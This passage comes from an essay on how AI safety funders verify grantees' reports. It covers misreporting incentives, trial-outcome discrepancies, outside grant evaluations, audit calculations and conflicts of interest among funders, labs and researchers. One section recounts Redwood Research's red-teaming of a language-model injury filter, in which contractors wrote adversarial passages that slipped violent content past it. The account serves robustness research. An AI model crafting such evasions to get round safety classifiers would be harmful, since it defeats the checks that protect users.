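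Mowshowitz is only one Recommender, and he was already a strong critic of the effective altruism community, whose organizations received most of the money. In 2021 he also thought SFF had more money than good places to put it, so most applicants only had to clear a threshold. But in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (2025), he reports that the 2024 and 2025 rounds had more good applications than SFF could fully support, and that he didn't have time to investigate all the promising ones seriously. Recommenders now have to choose among good applicants, and if they have to do so quickly, presentation may well matter more than it did in 2021.

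Mowshowitz's preferred remedy resembles the economists' fixed wage. He argues that repeatedly having to justify one's work distorts it, and he recommends unconditional grants to people who have earned a donor's trust, along with rewards for past achievements. He has a personal interest here, because anonymous donors support his own writing on these terms. The argument is still a good one for researchers who would do useful work whether or not anyone measured it. But the donor has to identify those people first, and probably has to rely on their accounts of earlier work. Rewards for past achievements have a similar weakness, since anyone who hopes for one has a reason to overstate the achievement.

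Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest putting the tasks that are easy to measure into one job and the rest into another. A funder could pay one team a set amount for each published result it rechecks, and give a second team a stable salary to explore new ideas. Our group would then no longer have to choose between writing a paper and testing its own best result.

### What happened in medical trials

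Some of these effects can be measured in clinical trials, because researchers first write a protocol stating what they will measure. In 2004 An-Wen Chan and three colleagues compared the protocols of 48 randomized trials with the published articles. Canada's main government funder of medical research had approved all 48 trials after rigorous peer review, and 15 of them appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. If careful selection by the funder could prevent favorable reporting, it should have done so in these trials.

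The researchers had measured 1,402 outcomes. In the median trial, 31% of the outcomes concerning benefits and 59% of those concerning harms had too little published data for others to include them in a combined analysis. Some of these omissions are innocent, since a journal article can't hold everything. But for outcomes concerning benefits, the odds of full reporting were 2.7 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 5.0) when the result was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce it. For example, a trial with that ratio could fully report 73% of its significant results and 50% of the others.

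In 19 of the 48 trials, the researchers had also changed the main outcomes between the protocol and the articles, and none of the articles mentioned it. Nine of these trials had changes that favored statistically significant results, four had changes that favored nonsignificant ones, five had both, and Chan's team could not classify the last. So the changes more often made the trial look better, as expected, but many did not.

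The most worrying result for a funder that relies on asking grantees came from a questionnaire. Chan's team asked the lead investigators whether they had left any outcomes out of their articles. Of the 35 who answered, 28 said no, although the team had found missing outcomes in their trials by reading the protocols. Some had probably just forgotten, since they had planned the trials several years earlier. Sending each investigator a list of the missing outcomes worked much better, and 37 of the 48 gave at least some details. Their most common reasons were that an outcome lacked clinical importance or that the result was not statistically significant.

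Other researchers have found similar discrepancies. *A systematic review of comparisons between protocols or registrations and full reports* (2018) includes a study of 152 surgical trials, 75 of which had discrepancies in their outcomes. The discrepancies favored statistically significant results in only 21 of those 75.

The comparison with AI safety is imperfect because medical researchers write for journals, which may prefer clear results, and a grantee on a private call with a funder doesn't face that pressure. But Chan's team could find the missing outcomes because the funder had kept a detailed plan for every trial, and general-support grants usually have no such plan.

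### Reasons to be candid

Grantees sometimes report a failure before anyone else notices it, as some ACX grantees did. Those who expect to deal with the same funder for years have a particular reason to be frank. If a grantmaker discovers in the fourth year that a group left a failed experiment out of its second-year report, she will start to doubt everything else the group has told her.

Company managers seem to feel a similar pressure. According to Smith, they disclose bad news more often than economic models predict for managers who care only about today's share price. Some may want a reputation for being forthcoming, and others may fear lawsuits. Such a reputation helps grantees most when the same people keep reading their reports, as often happens at Coefficient Giving. It helps less at SFF, where the Recommenders change, unless they talk to one another. Researchers who are leaving the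 field could speak most freely, but funders rarely ask them.

Repeat dealings don't always encourage openness, though. Grubb (2011), in *Developing a Reputation for Reticence*, considers someone who only sometimes has news to disclose and can therefore hide bad news by staying silent. This works better when others think it less likely that there was any news. So a group that rarely tells its funder anything, good or bad, may arouse less suspicion when it withholds bad news than a group that usually sends detailed updates.

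Unlike most companies and their investors, grantees and funders in AI safety also share the aim of preventing a catastrophe. A researcher with that aim should want the money to go to the best project, even if it is someone else's, and this probably makes many grantees more honest. But the same researcher usually believes their own project is unusually important, or they would be working on something else. Their commitment to the cause therefore gives them a reason to keep the project funded and to see its results in the best light.

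Funders can make it easier for grantees to admit failure. If a funder expects most grants to achieve little, as EA Funds does, a single failed project need not count heavily against a grantee. But such a funder also learns less from failure. If most good projects fail, a weak group can describe each disappointment as an ambitious project that didn't work out. The funder then has to judge whether the group chose a sensible project and ran it well, relying largely on information from the group itself.

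Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on controlling AI systems, is an unusually clear example of a grantee criticizing its own work. In 2022 its researchers tried to build a filter that would stop a language model from adding injuries to a story. They hoped the filter would never let an injury through, and saw the project as practice for preventing rare but disastrous behavior in more powerful systems. Contractors used special software to write passages that fooled the filter, and Redwood then trained the filter on thousands of them. Afterward, the contractors took 26 minutes to find each new passage that got through, up from 13. In its first post about the project, Redwood described this as a gain in robustness and as progress toward techniques that might substantially reduce the risk of deceptive AI.

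In the comments, a reader who had hoped for an improvement of many orders of magnitude, not a doubling, asked whether the project had worked. One of the researchers agreed that he had wanted more, but guessed that someone without the software would need at least several hours to find a clear failure. The team then ran further experiments and published a much less favorable account, which reported that the training had not reduced the rate of failures on randomly chosen passages. Using the software, one researcher had needed only about 40 minutes to write a passage in which a character dies violently but which the filter gave a 0.1% chance of containing an injury. The researchers wrote that their first post had been too positive in tone and that they regretted giving a misleading impression. They also declined to call the project proof that the method fails, because their own choices in training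 the filter could explain the poor results.

This looks like sincere overestimation, since the first post included the figures of 13 and 26 minutes that led the reader to question it. The correction also had help from outsiders who commented on a draft, including Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, and Oliver Habryka of the LTFF. Most progress reports go to one busy grantmaker and never get this kind of scrutiny.

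One reader welcomed Redwood's correction as a sign that people in the field could admit when they had overstated something. Critics later called the failure of Redwood's project "wholly unsurprising" after almost a decade of similar attempts by other researchers. Someone mentioned in the critique replied that they worried the critics' method of evaluation would make any ambitious research program look bad, especially early on.

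Redwood's main funder still gave it a large grant three years after the admission. But Redwood was already well known when it published the correction. A researcher with one funder and two months of salary left takes a much bigger risk by publishing a similar correction.

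## How can reports be checked, and what have checks found?

Funders can't count on grantees to publish corrections like Redwood's, so someone else has to check their reports. Outsiders have tried this a few times in AI safety. They could often confirm that a project had produced something, but could rarely tell how good it was or what would have happened without the grant.

### What an outsider can find online

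Nuño Sempere, in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021), tested how much one person could learn about LTFF grants from public information. He looked at the November 2018 and April 2019 rounds, whose grantees had had at least two years to produce something. He searched briefly for each grantee on Google and on LessWrong and the EA Forum, two websites where much of this community publishes. He contacted very few people, partly because involving others would have taken much more resources and partly to see how far he could get without them.

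He set aside five grants, worth $195,000, because of a perceived conflict of interest, and reviewed the other 23, worth $803,650. He judged six of these more successful than expected, five as successful as expected, three less successful than hoped and three unsuccessful. He found very little information about the remaining six.

Of the 23 grants, 11 (48%) did at least as well as expected. If all six of the unknown projects had gone well, the figure would be 74%. By amount of money granted, the range is wider, from 41% to 76%, because the grants Sempere couldn't assess were larger than average. He put the success rate at 30% to 40%, somewhat lower than his counts imply.

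At first he was inclined to treat a lack of information as a sign of failure, much as Milgrom's skeptical buyer would. But when he followed up on some of these grants, he learned that a few grantees had done work that was unpublished or hard to find, so extreme skepticism would have been unfair to them.

When a reader asked what "expected" meant, Sempere replied that he had judged each grant by whether it achieved the purpose in the fund's published rationale or something similarly valuable. He had no access to the applications. A modest project that did what it promised therefore counts as much as an important one, and another reader pointed out that nearly all of the value could have come from a single grant. If a fund hopes for a few very large successes, counting successes is a poor way to judge whether it is doing well. Sempere was at first disappointed by his results, while one reader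 thought they were so positive that the LTFF might be taking too little risk.

Sempere published two of his assessments as samples. One covered a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles to make videos about AI alignment. His videos had averaged about 20,000 views at the time of the grant, and the nine he made afterward averaged 107,000. Anyone can check these numbers, but they don't measure whether the videos persuaded anyone to become a researcher or a donor, which Sempere considered the more important question. The other covered a $50,000 grant to the organizer of Kocherga, a community center in Moscow. The center's website was in Russian, so Sempere asked the organizer, who told him that the grant had kept the center open until 2020 and that it had since become financially independent. Sempere rated the grant as successful as expected. That assessment relied mainly on the organizer's self-report,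 although the evaluation as a whole was based on public information.

Sempere showed the full version, which goes through the grants one by one, to some of the LTFF's managers, and some of them found it at least somewhat useful. He decided not to publish it because he thought that grantees might find public judgments unfair or stressful, that most of those who failed had taken a worthwhile risk in good faith, and that a mistake could seriously harm the person it concerned. These are good reasons, but his decision meant that donors couldn't check the totals.

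The head of EA Funds at the time welcomed the evaluation and suggested paying $2,000 for any review that received enough votes on the EA Forum, regardless of its conclusions, so that nobody would earn more by writing a favorable review. One 2019 grantee gave permission to publish the assessment of their grant. A colleague who had read the private version said that few of the results were surprising and that regular readers of the two forums could probably have guessed most of them. This agreement is reassuring if reputations in the field are accurate, but it is weaker confirmation than it looks because people form those reputations partly from the same forum posts that Sempere searched.

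Three years later, another outsider examined a single grant in more detail. *Review of past grants*, a forum post from June 2024, concerns $100,000 that the LTFF awarded to Lone Pine Games in July 2022. The grant was for developing and marketing a video game about the stop button problem, the difficulty of building an AI system that will let people switch it off. Almost two years after the award, the outsider could find no mention of the game online except on the fund's own page. The fund manager who had investigated the application agreed that the grant looked bad in retrospect, but said that most early-stage projects of this kind end the same way.

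The author also claimed to have found numerous other grants with little to show for the money, many of them worse, but did not list them. One of the LTFF's managers asked for the list to compare it with the fund's internal progress reports. That comparison would have been valuable because it would have shown how often grantees' accounts disagree with the public evidence, which a single striking failure can't show. Several readers asked for a review of a fair sample rather than a single case.

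### What an evaluator can learn from a fund's files

In 2023 Giving What We Can, which recommends charities and funds to donors, evaluated two funds that made AI safety grants: the LTFF and the Emerging Challenges Fund of Longview Philanthropy, which also advises large donors. The evaluators spent about ten researcher-days on each organization they evaluated that year, a lot of it on planning and discussion.

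The evaluators of Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund saw much more than Sempere had. According to Townsend (2023), *Evaluation report — Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund*, Longview showed them almost the full case for several of the fund's grants and, for the rest, what it had told donors. It also shared some or all of its reasoning on six other grants or investigations, along with its internal procedures, grantee questionnaires and list of advisers. Longview withheld important details about some grants because they were sensitive. The evaluators saw only one proposal that Longview had rejected after thorough consideration, so they learned little about how it turns projects down.

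The evaluators mostly judged how Longview made its decisions. For one technical grant, Longview had consulted two well-qualified independent advisers and an earlier funder, and had collected references on the people involved. The evaluators found no significant gaps in the reasoning, but they had no direct experience in the area and had to rely on Longview and its advisers for most of the key premises.

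The evaluators also checked the results of one older grant. Longview had forecast what the grantee would achieve on several measures but had never fully compared the forecasts with the results. Using public information, the evaluators found that the grantee had done at least as well as forecast. This is encouraging, but it is only one grant, and the evaluators already knew the grantee. Longview told them that it now checks its forecasts only when it renews a grant, so its record will leave out grantees that never return for more funding. Habryka's plan for the LTFF would have left them out too.

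There are good reasons to judge the Emerging Challenges Fund by its process. The fund was young, and other funders would have paid for many of its projects anyway, so even an excellent result wouldn't show what its money had added. But a careful process can still lead to bad decisions if the information behind it is too favorable. For the older grant, Longview had reviewed the grantee's own impact evaluation in reasonable depth, but it said nothing negative about the track records of the people it was funding. Townsend took this as a sign of some lack of balance.

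Giving What We Can's *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* describes the LTFF as having high-quality applicants and a good basic process for choosing among them, but needing to answer applicants faster and record more and better reasoning for its grants. Missing reasoning makes later evaluation much harder, because evaluators can't compare a grant's results with what the fund expected.

Giving What We Can recommended both funds, partly because it knew of no clearly better option for donors who wanted to reduce catastrophic risks. It thought Longview had the better process but did not conclude that Longview made better grants. It planned to split the money in its own Risks and Resilience Fund equally between the two.

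Giving What We Can also had conflicts of interest. It had started Longview's fund in 2022 and written the fund's public grant reports, and it belonged to the same legal entity as EA Funds. Partway through the evaluation, it gave up its role in the Longview fund's communications. Townsend also criticized Giving What We Can's own public reports for leaving out the possible downsides that Longview discussed internally.

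The conclusions stayed in use for almost three years. In 2025 Giving What We Can allowed about 20 researcher-days for each evaluation, but *Our 2025 evaluations of evaluators* covers only two organizations, both in global health and wellbeing. Giving What We Can planned to return to the LTFF and the Emerging Challenges Fund next, but before it could, both announced that they were closing. Giving What We Can's *Risks and Resilience Fund* lists payments to both funds as late as the summer of 2026.

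That year it approached eight grantmakers and charity evaluators that work on catastrophic risks. According to Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026), only Longview's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund was available and ready for evaluation. EA Funds has agreed to an evaluation of its new Transformative AI Fund in early 2027, when the fund should have made enough grants to judge.

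### When the evaluated organization pays

AI Safety Camp puts newcomers to the field into small teams that work on a research project for a few weeks. Its organizers paid Arb Research, a consultancy, $10,000 to assess the program's impact. Sam Holton and Misha Yagudin published the results in January 2024. Yagudin and Arb's other director had both attended the camp and had friends in its community, so Holton, who had no connection with the camp, led the investigation. Arb's directors and the camp's organizers commented on a draft.

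Holton and Yagudin drew much of their evidence from sources other than participants' own accounts. They surveyed people from every camp and received 24 replies, about 10% of all participants. Because the replies could be biased, they also looked up 101 people from three online camps and compared their publications before and after the camp. However, the report's lists of notable papers and of jobs that alumni had found came from the organizers' own case for funding.

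The two methods gave different results. Four of the 24 respondents, or 17%, said that the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research. If it was pivotal for none of the non-respondents, the share would be 4 of 249, or 1.6%. Of the 101 people in the search, 21 had published on AI or AI safety after the camp but not before. The evaluators removed those who already had research experience in AI or a related field, which left eight who had plausibly changed careers because of the camp. From this they estimated that 5% to 10% of participants become AI safety researchers who wouldn't have done so without the camp.

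Holton and Yagudin then assumed 100 participants a year and a budget of $60,000 to $300,000. On those assumptions, the cost per new researcher could be anywhere from $6,000 (a small budget and ten new researchers) to $60,000 (a large budget and five). Their summary, however, gave a range of $12,000 to $30,000, which they got by combining the small budget with the low success rate and the large budget with the high one. This would be reasonable if more money made the camp more successful, but they had no data on whether it did.

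The evaluation also had no control group. The best way to measure the camp's effect would be to follow similar people who didn't attend, such as applicants it narrowly rejected. There may have been few of these, since one former participant recalled that the 2018 camp accepted about 80% of applicants. Holton and Yagudin compared costs instead. They calculated that the LTFF paid people an average of $53,000 a year to build up their skills, which made the camp look like a cheap way to produce researchers. But the camp usually reaches people at an earlier stage, as the evaluators acknowledged, and many of its alumni need further training before anyone will hire them. The evaluators did not try to judge the quality of the alumni's research because they thought doing so would be too difficult.

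AI Safety Camp's organizers needed a good result because they were raising money to keep the camp going, and their appeal to donors quoted Arb's preliminary figure of $12,000 to $30,000. One organizer later said that they had wanted neutral research and wouldn't have wanted Arb to hide anything bad. Holton had expected to find almost no real career changes and was surprised to find several. This makes deliberate flattery less likely. Anyone who doubts the main estimate can repeat the search of publications.

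A more serious problem with commissioned evaluations is that the client can often decide whether to publish them. Suppose ten organizations each commission an evaluation, and five are favorable and five unfavorable. If the organizations publish all the favorable evaluations but only one of the unfavorable ones, donors see a success rate of 83% instead of 50%, even if every evaluator was honest.

The LTFF has also paid for some retrospective evaluation, but one of its managers said in a reply to *Review of past grants* that the fund was "unhappy with the results". The manager didn't explain why. The work may have been poor, or it may have been good but unflattering, and outsiders can't tell which. Funders could avoid this suspicion by choosing the evaluator themselves and promising, before the findings are known, to publish them.

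### What each kind of check can verify

Funders don't have to wait for a full evaluation of this kind. They can build checks into ordinary grants, though each verifies something different.

| Check | What it can verify | Main weakness | Who bears most of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milestones fixed in advance | Whether the grantee delivered what it promised | Discourages sensible changes of plan | The grantmaker, before the grant starts |
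| Review by a specialist stranger | How good the work is | Few specialists are strangers | The funder, who pays the reviewer |
| Random audits | Whether a report matches the grantee's records | Most audits fall on honest grantees | The funder and the audited grantees |
| Records shared between funders | Whether a grantee's accounts are consistent | One mistaken account can mislead several funders | Grantees, who lose some privacy |
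| Payment after results | Whether a result exists before the funder pays | Shuts out people without savings | The grantee |

Milestones would have helped with our three-person group, which promised a test for everyday use and delivered a collection of examples from small models. The funder could have held back half of the $400,000 until the test worked on at least one large commercial model. The group would then have had to discuss its change of goal with the grantmaker instead of leaving it out of the report. But it might also have kept working on a hopeless test for another year because its salaries depended on the withheld money.

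The LTFF has sometimes paid grants in stages, but it did not do so for the video game. One of its managers said in reply to *Review of past grants* that this might have been a good idea, but that agreeing on concrete criteria could easily double the time needed to evaluate an application. If that meant three more hours for each of the 263 grants the fund made in its busiest year, the managers would have needed almost 800 more hours, or about a third of the 2,400 they might have had. Reserving staged payments for the largest grants would be more practical. Longview made part of at least one grant depend on how the first year went, but it has not published the result.

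Without agreed criteria, funders also find it hard to ask for their money back. The same LTFF manager was nervous about reclaiming a grant for unsatisfactory progress unless both sides had defined satisfactory progress beforehand. The manager was much more willing to reclaim money that a grantee had spent on something else, but believed that the game's developer had worked the promised hours. With no game to look at, the fund had only the hours left to verify. LTFF grantees sent in progress reports every six months, so the fund had at least the developer's own account.

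A specialist from outside the grantee's circle could assess the research itself, not just whether milestones were met. One participant in the 2024 discussion thought the LTFF might reasonably spend 2% to 8% of its budget on evaluation. On an average grant of $40,000, that is $800 to $3,200, which would pay for 8 to 32 hours of a specialist's time at $100 an hour. That is enough to read a paper closely and perhaps rerun a small experiment. But AI safety funders seem to use outside experts mainly to decide on applications, as Longview did with its two advisers. Neither Sempere nor Townsend nor Arb's evaluators judged the quality of grantees' research.

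Past grants are hard to evaluate even in fields with much better data. GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, compares what its grants achieved with what it had expected, a practice that its *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026) calls extremely rare among funders. One such review covered about $45 million in grants to five programs that advised governments on health services. GiveWell concluded that the grants had broadly met their stated objectives, but it was highly uncertain because its data sources disagreed and it couldn't know what would have happened without the grants. GiveWell can also afford more checking because its grants are larger. An LTFF manager noted that its average grant was over $5 million, more than a hundred times the LTFF's average.

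Random audits would let a funder examine a few grants closely instead of examining them all superficially. A reader of *Review of past grants* suggested sending every grantee a form that showed what they had written in their application and asked how well they had achieved it, then checking a random sample of the answers. Another reader doubted that this would make self-assessments trustworthy, and preferred that outsiders check whether each project had taken place at all, even if only very quickly. None of the main AI safety funders appears to have published the results of random audits, so how well such audits would work is largely guesswork.

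Funders can check reports more cheaply by sharing records. A second funder with our group's original application could have asked what happened to the promised test. Longview sometimes exchanged its internal reasoning with another funder, although Townsend saw only references to this, not detailed examples. The applications that Lightcone Commons received from the LTFF mostly contain plans, so a record of what each grantee promised and later delivered would be more useful for catching exaggeration.

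Grantees might be less candid if they knew every funder would read such a record. Our group might tell a grantmaker it trusts that the test failed on the large model, but not if four other funders would see this a week later. Asking for permission first, as the LTFF did, protects grantees who have good reasons for privacy, but it also lets grantees with an embarrassing record refuse.

Paying after results protects the funder most, because the funder doesn't have to rely on promises. But the funder still has to judge the results, and our three researchers would have to go two years without salaries. Sempere noticed that grantees who had already done the kind of work they applied to do were significantly more successful. He thought this pointed toward a system in which people first work for free, show that they can do it and get paid later, but he warned that it had disadvantages. For example,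 it would favor people who had savings or another funder. AI safety funders pay for most work in advance, so they have little experience with this method. Paying in stages is a compromise, since the first payment supports the work and the next depends on the results.

### How many audits would deter exaggeration?

A simple example shows how demanding random audits would be. The figures are invented, except for the LTFF's 263 grants. Suppose an exaggerated report wins a grantee an extra $100,000 if nobody detects it, and costs the grantee $400,000 in future grants if somebody does. If the chance of detection is q, the average gain from exaggerating is

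(1 − q) × $100,000 − q × $400,000

The expected gain from misreporting is zero when the chance of detection, q, is 20%, since an 80% chance of gaining $100,000 balances a 20% chance of losing $400,000. If q is any higher, a grantee who cares only about money does better by reporting honestly.

But auditors won't catch every exaggeration. If they detect half of the exaggerations in the reports they audit, the funder has to audit 40% of its grants to have a 20% chance of detecting a given exaggeration (0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2). For the LTFF, that would have meant auditing about 105 of the 263 grants. At ten hours per audit, this would have taken 1,050 hours, more than two-fifths of the time its managers might have had for all their work.

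The number of audits needed depends heavily on how much a grantee would lose if caught. If a grantee would lose only $100,000, the chance of detection has to exceed 50%, and even auditing every grant would not quite achieve that. A researcher who plans to leave the field may have nothing to lose. A harsher penalty would reduce the number of audits needed, and with a loss of $1.9 million the funder would have to audit only 10% of its grants. But few LTFF grantees could ever have expected that much money, and it would be cruel to end someone's career over a flattering paragraph in a report.

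Honest grantees would bear much of the burden of audits. If a fifth of all reports were exaggerated, about 84 of the 105 audits would be of honest reports. Each of these grantees would have to find old experiments, explain why they abandoned parts of the plan and answer an auditor's questions. If this took ten hours each, they would lose 840 hours of research time. Auditors would also make mistakes. If they wrongly accused 5% of these grantees, about four would each lose $400,000. Others would learn to protect themselves by writing vaguer reports, which would leave grantmakers knowing less than before.

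A funder could get some of the benefit at a much lower cost by auditing 26 randomly chosen grants, a tenth of the total, without penalizing anyone for honest mistakes or excessive optimism. Grantees would then have less reason to hide failed experiments from the auditors. By the calculation above, 26 audits would be far too few to deter a determined exaggerator, but the funder would learn roughly how common exaggeration is and how much to discount favorable reports. If the auditors found exaggeration in four of the 26 reports and usually catch half of it, the true number would be around eight, or 30%. The margin of error would be wide, but most funders currently have no estimate. The funder would still need auditors who understand the research well enough to recognize an exaggeration, and in a field this small, many of them would already know the people they were auditing.

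## How closely are grantmakers, evaluators and grantees connected?

People in AI safety have worked for one another, sat on one another's boards, shared houses and married. Many have been open about these ties, so outsiders can trace a good number of them from what they and their organizations have published.

### Kinds of tie

Employment ties are the easiest to document. Ajeya Cotra led Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety program in 2024 and now works on risks from advanced AI at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, according to METR's *Ajeya Cotra*. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving considering a grant to METR may therefore be judging the work of a former boss.

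A job that someone hopes to get can create as much of a conflict of interest as one they have had, but people rarely announce that they are looking. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving hired Caleb Watney, who had co-founded and co-led the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank it had funded from early on. Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026) credits Luke Muehlhauser, who ran its US AI policy grantmaking, with helping to recruit him. The two presumably discussed the job while Watney was still co-leading IFP.

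Some grantmakers sit on grantees' boards. An older page on Redwood Research's website, *Ajeya Cotra*, lists Cotra as a board member at a time when she led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking for technical research. A board member can question the leadership and look at the accounts, which helps the grantmaker detect hidden action. But a board member also has a legal duty to act in the nonprofit's interest, while a grantmaker must be willing to stop funding it. Similarly, one of SFF's two advisers also sat on the board of the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which received a lot of money through SFF's rounds. Another board member of the initiative stayed out of SFF's evaluations, saying that taking part would be a major conflict of interest.

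Grantmakers also work alongside the people they might fund. In 2023 Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, announced in *Taking a leave of absence from Open Philanthropy* that he would work directly on AI safety for about three months, and possibly more. He wanted to help the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and others write safety standards for AI companies. Evan Hubinger has been both an LTFF fund manager and a mentor at MATS, which the LTFF funded. Friendships are harder to document, but Arb Research's directors disclosed theirs when they evaluated AI Safety Camp.

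Shared housing, romance and family all came together in one grant.

### Thirty million dollars and a board seat

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $10 million a year for three years to OpenAI, then a small nonprofit. OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, but Open Philanthropy proposed instead to support OpenAI as a whole and have Karnofsky join the board. He and one other board member would oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work. He planned to visit about once a week and to press for research on alignment, analysis of future policy problems and high-quality basic research.

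Open Philanthropy (2017) wrote that it made the grant more for this partnership than for the work the money would fund. It thought that if AI that could transform society arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk. It therefore wanted a close relationship with OpenAI, and was willing to spend much more on it than on any earlier AI risk grant.

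The write-up has two sentences of disclosures near the end. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was also engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela.

Open Philanthropy had relied heavily on its technical advisers when it picked OpenAI and DeepMind as the organizations most worth getting close to, and it consulted its advisers again about the grant. It did not specify what part Amodei and Christiano had played. It counted the informal relationships as an advantage because they would make communication easier. This was reasonable, since the plan could only work if OpenAI's leaders listened to Karnofsky. But Amodei and Christiano, who were among the people best placed to spot flaws in the plan, worked for OpenAI and lived with Karnofsky, who would join its board.

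Open Philanthropy planned an informal review every year and a deeper one after three years. One of the main questions was whether the partnership had changed anything at OpenAI, so here too Open Philanthropy would be evaluating its own executive director, and much of the evidence would probably come from him. It does not appear to have published the answers.

People still argue about whether Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was a mistake. One commenter in *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, who had reread messages from the time and talked to Karnofsky, saw effectively no chance that OpenAI would have failed to start without the money. The commenter thought it more likely that OpenAI would have raised its next round before 2019, or that its earlier donors would have given more.

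Another commenter replied that money buys attempts, and compared research to drawing balls from an urn. If each attempt cost $1 million and had a 1% chance of producing a breakthrough, a $30 million grant would give OpenAI a 26% chance of at least one, assuming it had no other money. If it already had $100 million, the grant would raise its chance from 63% to 73%. If it had $1 billion, the most its original donors had in theory pledged, the grant would make almost no difference. The first commenter rejected the analogy. This commenter had sat on the board of Vicarious, another AI lab, and seen investors put money into it after much smaller advances.

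Other critics object more to the endorsement than to the money. They argue that Open Philanthropy's support helped OpenAI recruit talented people and softened criticism from a community that might otherwise have opposed it. These effects are very hard to measure, but the objection is serious because it would hold even if OpenAI could easily have raised the $30 million elsewhere.

Karnofsky discussed the grant in a Dwarkesh Podcast interview, *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*. He agreed that OpenAI had helped speed up AI progress and that this was bad, other things being equal, because it left less time to prepare. But he thought OpenAI had also done good things and set important precedents. The commenter who had talked to him said Karnofsky had encouraged OpenAI's other leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but admitted that it is hard to tell how much difference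 one board member makes.

Any influence the seat gave Open Philanthropy did not last. Karnofsky had left the board by November 2023, when it fired OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. Helen Toner, one of the four directors who voted to remove him, had previously worked at Open Philanthropy and been an LTFF fund manager. She later said that Altman always had an innocent-sounding explanation for whatever worried the board, and that after years of this the four could no longer believe what he told them. OpenAI did not respond to a request for comment from Fortune (2024), so this is only her side. If Toner is right, even directors with formal power over OpenAI had to rely on self-reporting they couldn't trust.

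In a discussion of Coefficient Giving's hiring in 2026, one reader called the grant fairly terrible in hindsight and asked for public reflection on what went wrong. In an earlier discussion, another reader had warned against looking for someone to blame, because a detailed investigation needs the cooperation of the people involved.

The relationships continued after the grant ended. Both Amodeis became vice presidents at OpenAI, then left to co-found Anthropic, a competing AI company. Karnofsky married Daniela Amodei, who is now Anthropic's president. When the careers organization 80,000 Hours interviewed him, its show notes mentioned the marriage and disclosed that Open Philanthropy was 80,000 Hours' largest donor.

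Karnofsky later left Open Philanthropy's staff but stayed on its board for the time being. In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, he explained that he was no longer much involved in grantmaking and wanted to end confusion about his role in funding decisions, especially given his wife's job. By July 2025, when he recorded 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of amazing opportunities to make AI safer*, he was working at Anthropic himself.

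### People with several roles

Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), were two of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF) twelve Recommenders in 2025. SFF recommended $1,607,000 for MIRI that year. In 2024, when SFF did not name either of them among its Recommenders, it recommended $54,000 for MIRI, according to its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024).

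MIRI's thirtyfold increase is weak evidence of influence by Bourgon and Soares, because they were on the Main Track and 97% of the money came from the Freedom Track. The Freedom Track's Recommenders were also handing out more than four times as much as in 2024. Most of the $1,607,000 was a pledge to match other donations, so MIRI could collect that part only by raising money elsewhere. The Main Track accounted for $46,000, and SFF doesn't publish how each Recommender scored an applicant. MIRI was also due to receive half of a $593,000 recommendation on behalf of a separate research program, and $251,000 of that came from the Main Track. Recommenders on different tracks can talk to one another, so the figures don't rule out influence.

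In 2024 SFF recommended $33,000 for the Balsa Policy Institute, all of it from the Freedom Track. Zvi Mowshowitz, Balsa's founder, was one of that track's three Recommenders. The published total doesn't show whether he scored Balsa.

SFF supports other funders too. In the same round it recommended $530,000 for the ARM Fund and $522,000 for Longview Philanthropy, so the grantmakers at both are also SFF grantees. Scott Alexander, who runs ACX Grants, was one of that year's Recommenders.

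Oliver Habryka has had more of these roles than most people. He judged applicants as an LTFF fund manager. He heads Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind the forum LessWrong, and built its new funding platform, Lightcone Commons, through which several funders will give. In Chen, *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, he discusses his plans for a better S-process platform with Austin Chen, who was starting an incubator for software projects. Habryka has also applied for money, and in 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $1,311,000 for Lightcone, plus about $1.2 million that Lightcone would receive on behalf of four other projects.

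Such overlaps were part of the LTFF's design, because its managers had other jobs in the field. Asya Bergal worked at Open Philanthropy while she chaired the fund. She found that the LTFF's applications gave her a better sense of what Open Philanthropy might fund, and her experience at the LTFF led her to push her Open Philanthropy colleagues to decide faster. Both funders probably benefited from the overlap.

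When funders share staff, applying to two of them may give an applicant only one real chance. Suppose two funders each wrongly reject 30% of good applicants. If they judge independently, only 9% of good applicants will be rejected by both, but if both follow the same person's advice, 30% will be.

### Moves between funders, grantees and AI companies

People also move between funders and research organizations. Carlsmith's *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* mentions in its footnotes that two members of Open Philanthropy's research staff moved to nonprofits in the field in 2025. Tom Davidson went to Forethought early in the year, and Lukas Finnveden went to Redwood Research in the summer. Coefficient Giving made a $36.6 million grant to Redwood a few months later. Redwood had been a major grantee for years, so there is no particular reason to think Finnveden's move affected the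 decision. But anyone at Coefficient Giving who worked on the grant was judging a recent colleague's new employer, and another colleague had been on Redwood's board.

Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic in November 2025, after almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, to help design the character of its AI model, Claude. Under terms he negotiated, Anthropic has to approve what he publishes about his work there, but he can write about other subjects, including AI, as long as he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He acknowledged that informal pressure might still affect him. He also took seriously the objection that Anthropic already employs too many of the people who worry about AI safety, which could make the field less willing to criticize the company. He joined anyway, mainly because he thought he could do this work better there. When a grantmaker moves to Anthropic, funders also lose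 a specialist who could assess the company's work as an outsider.

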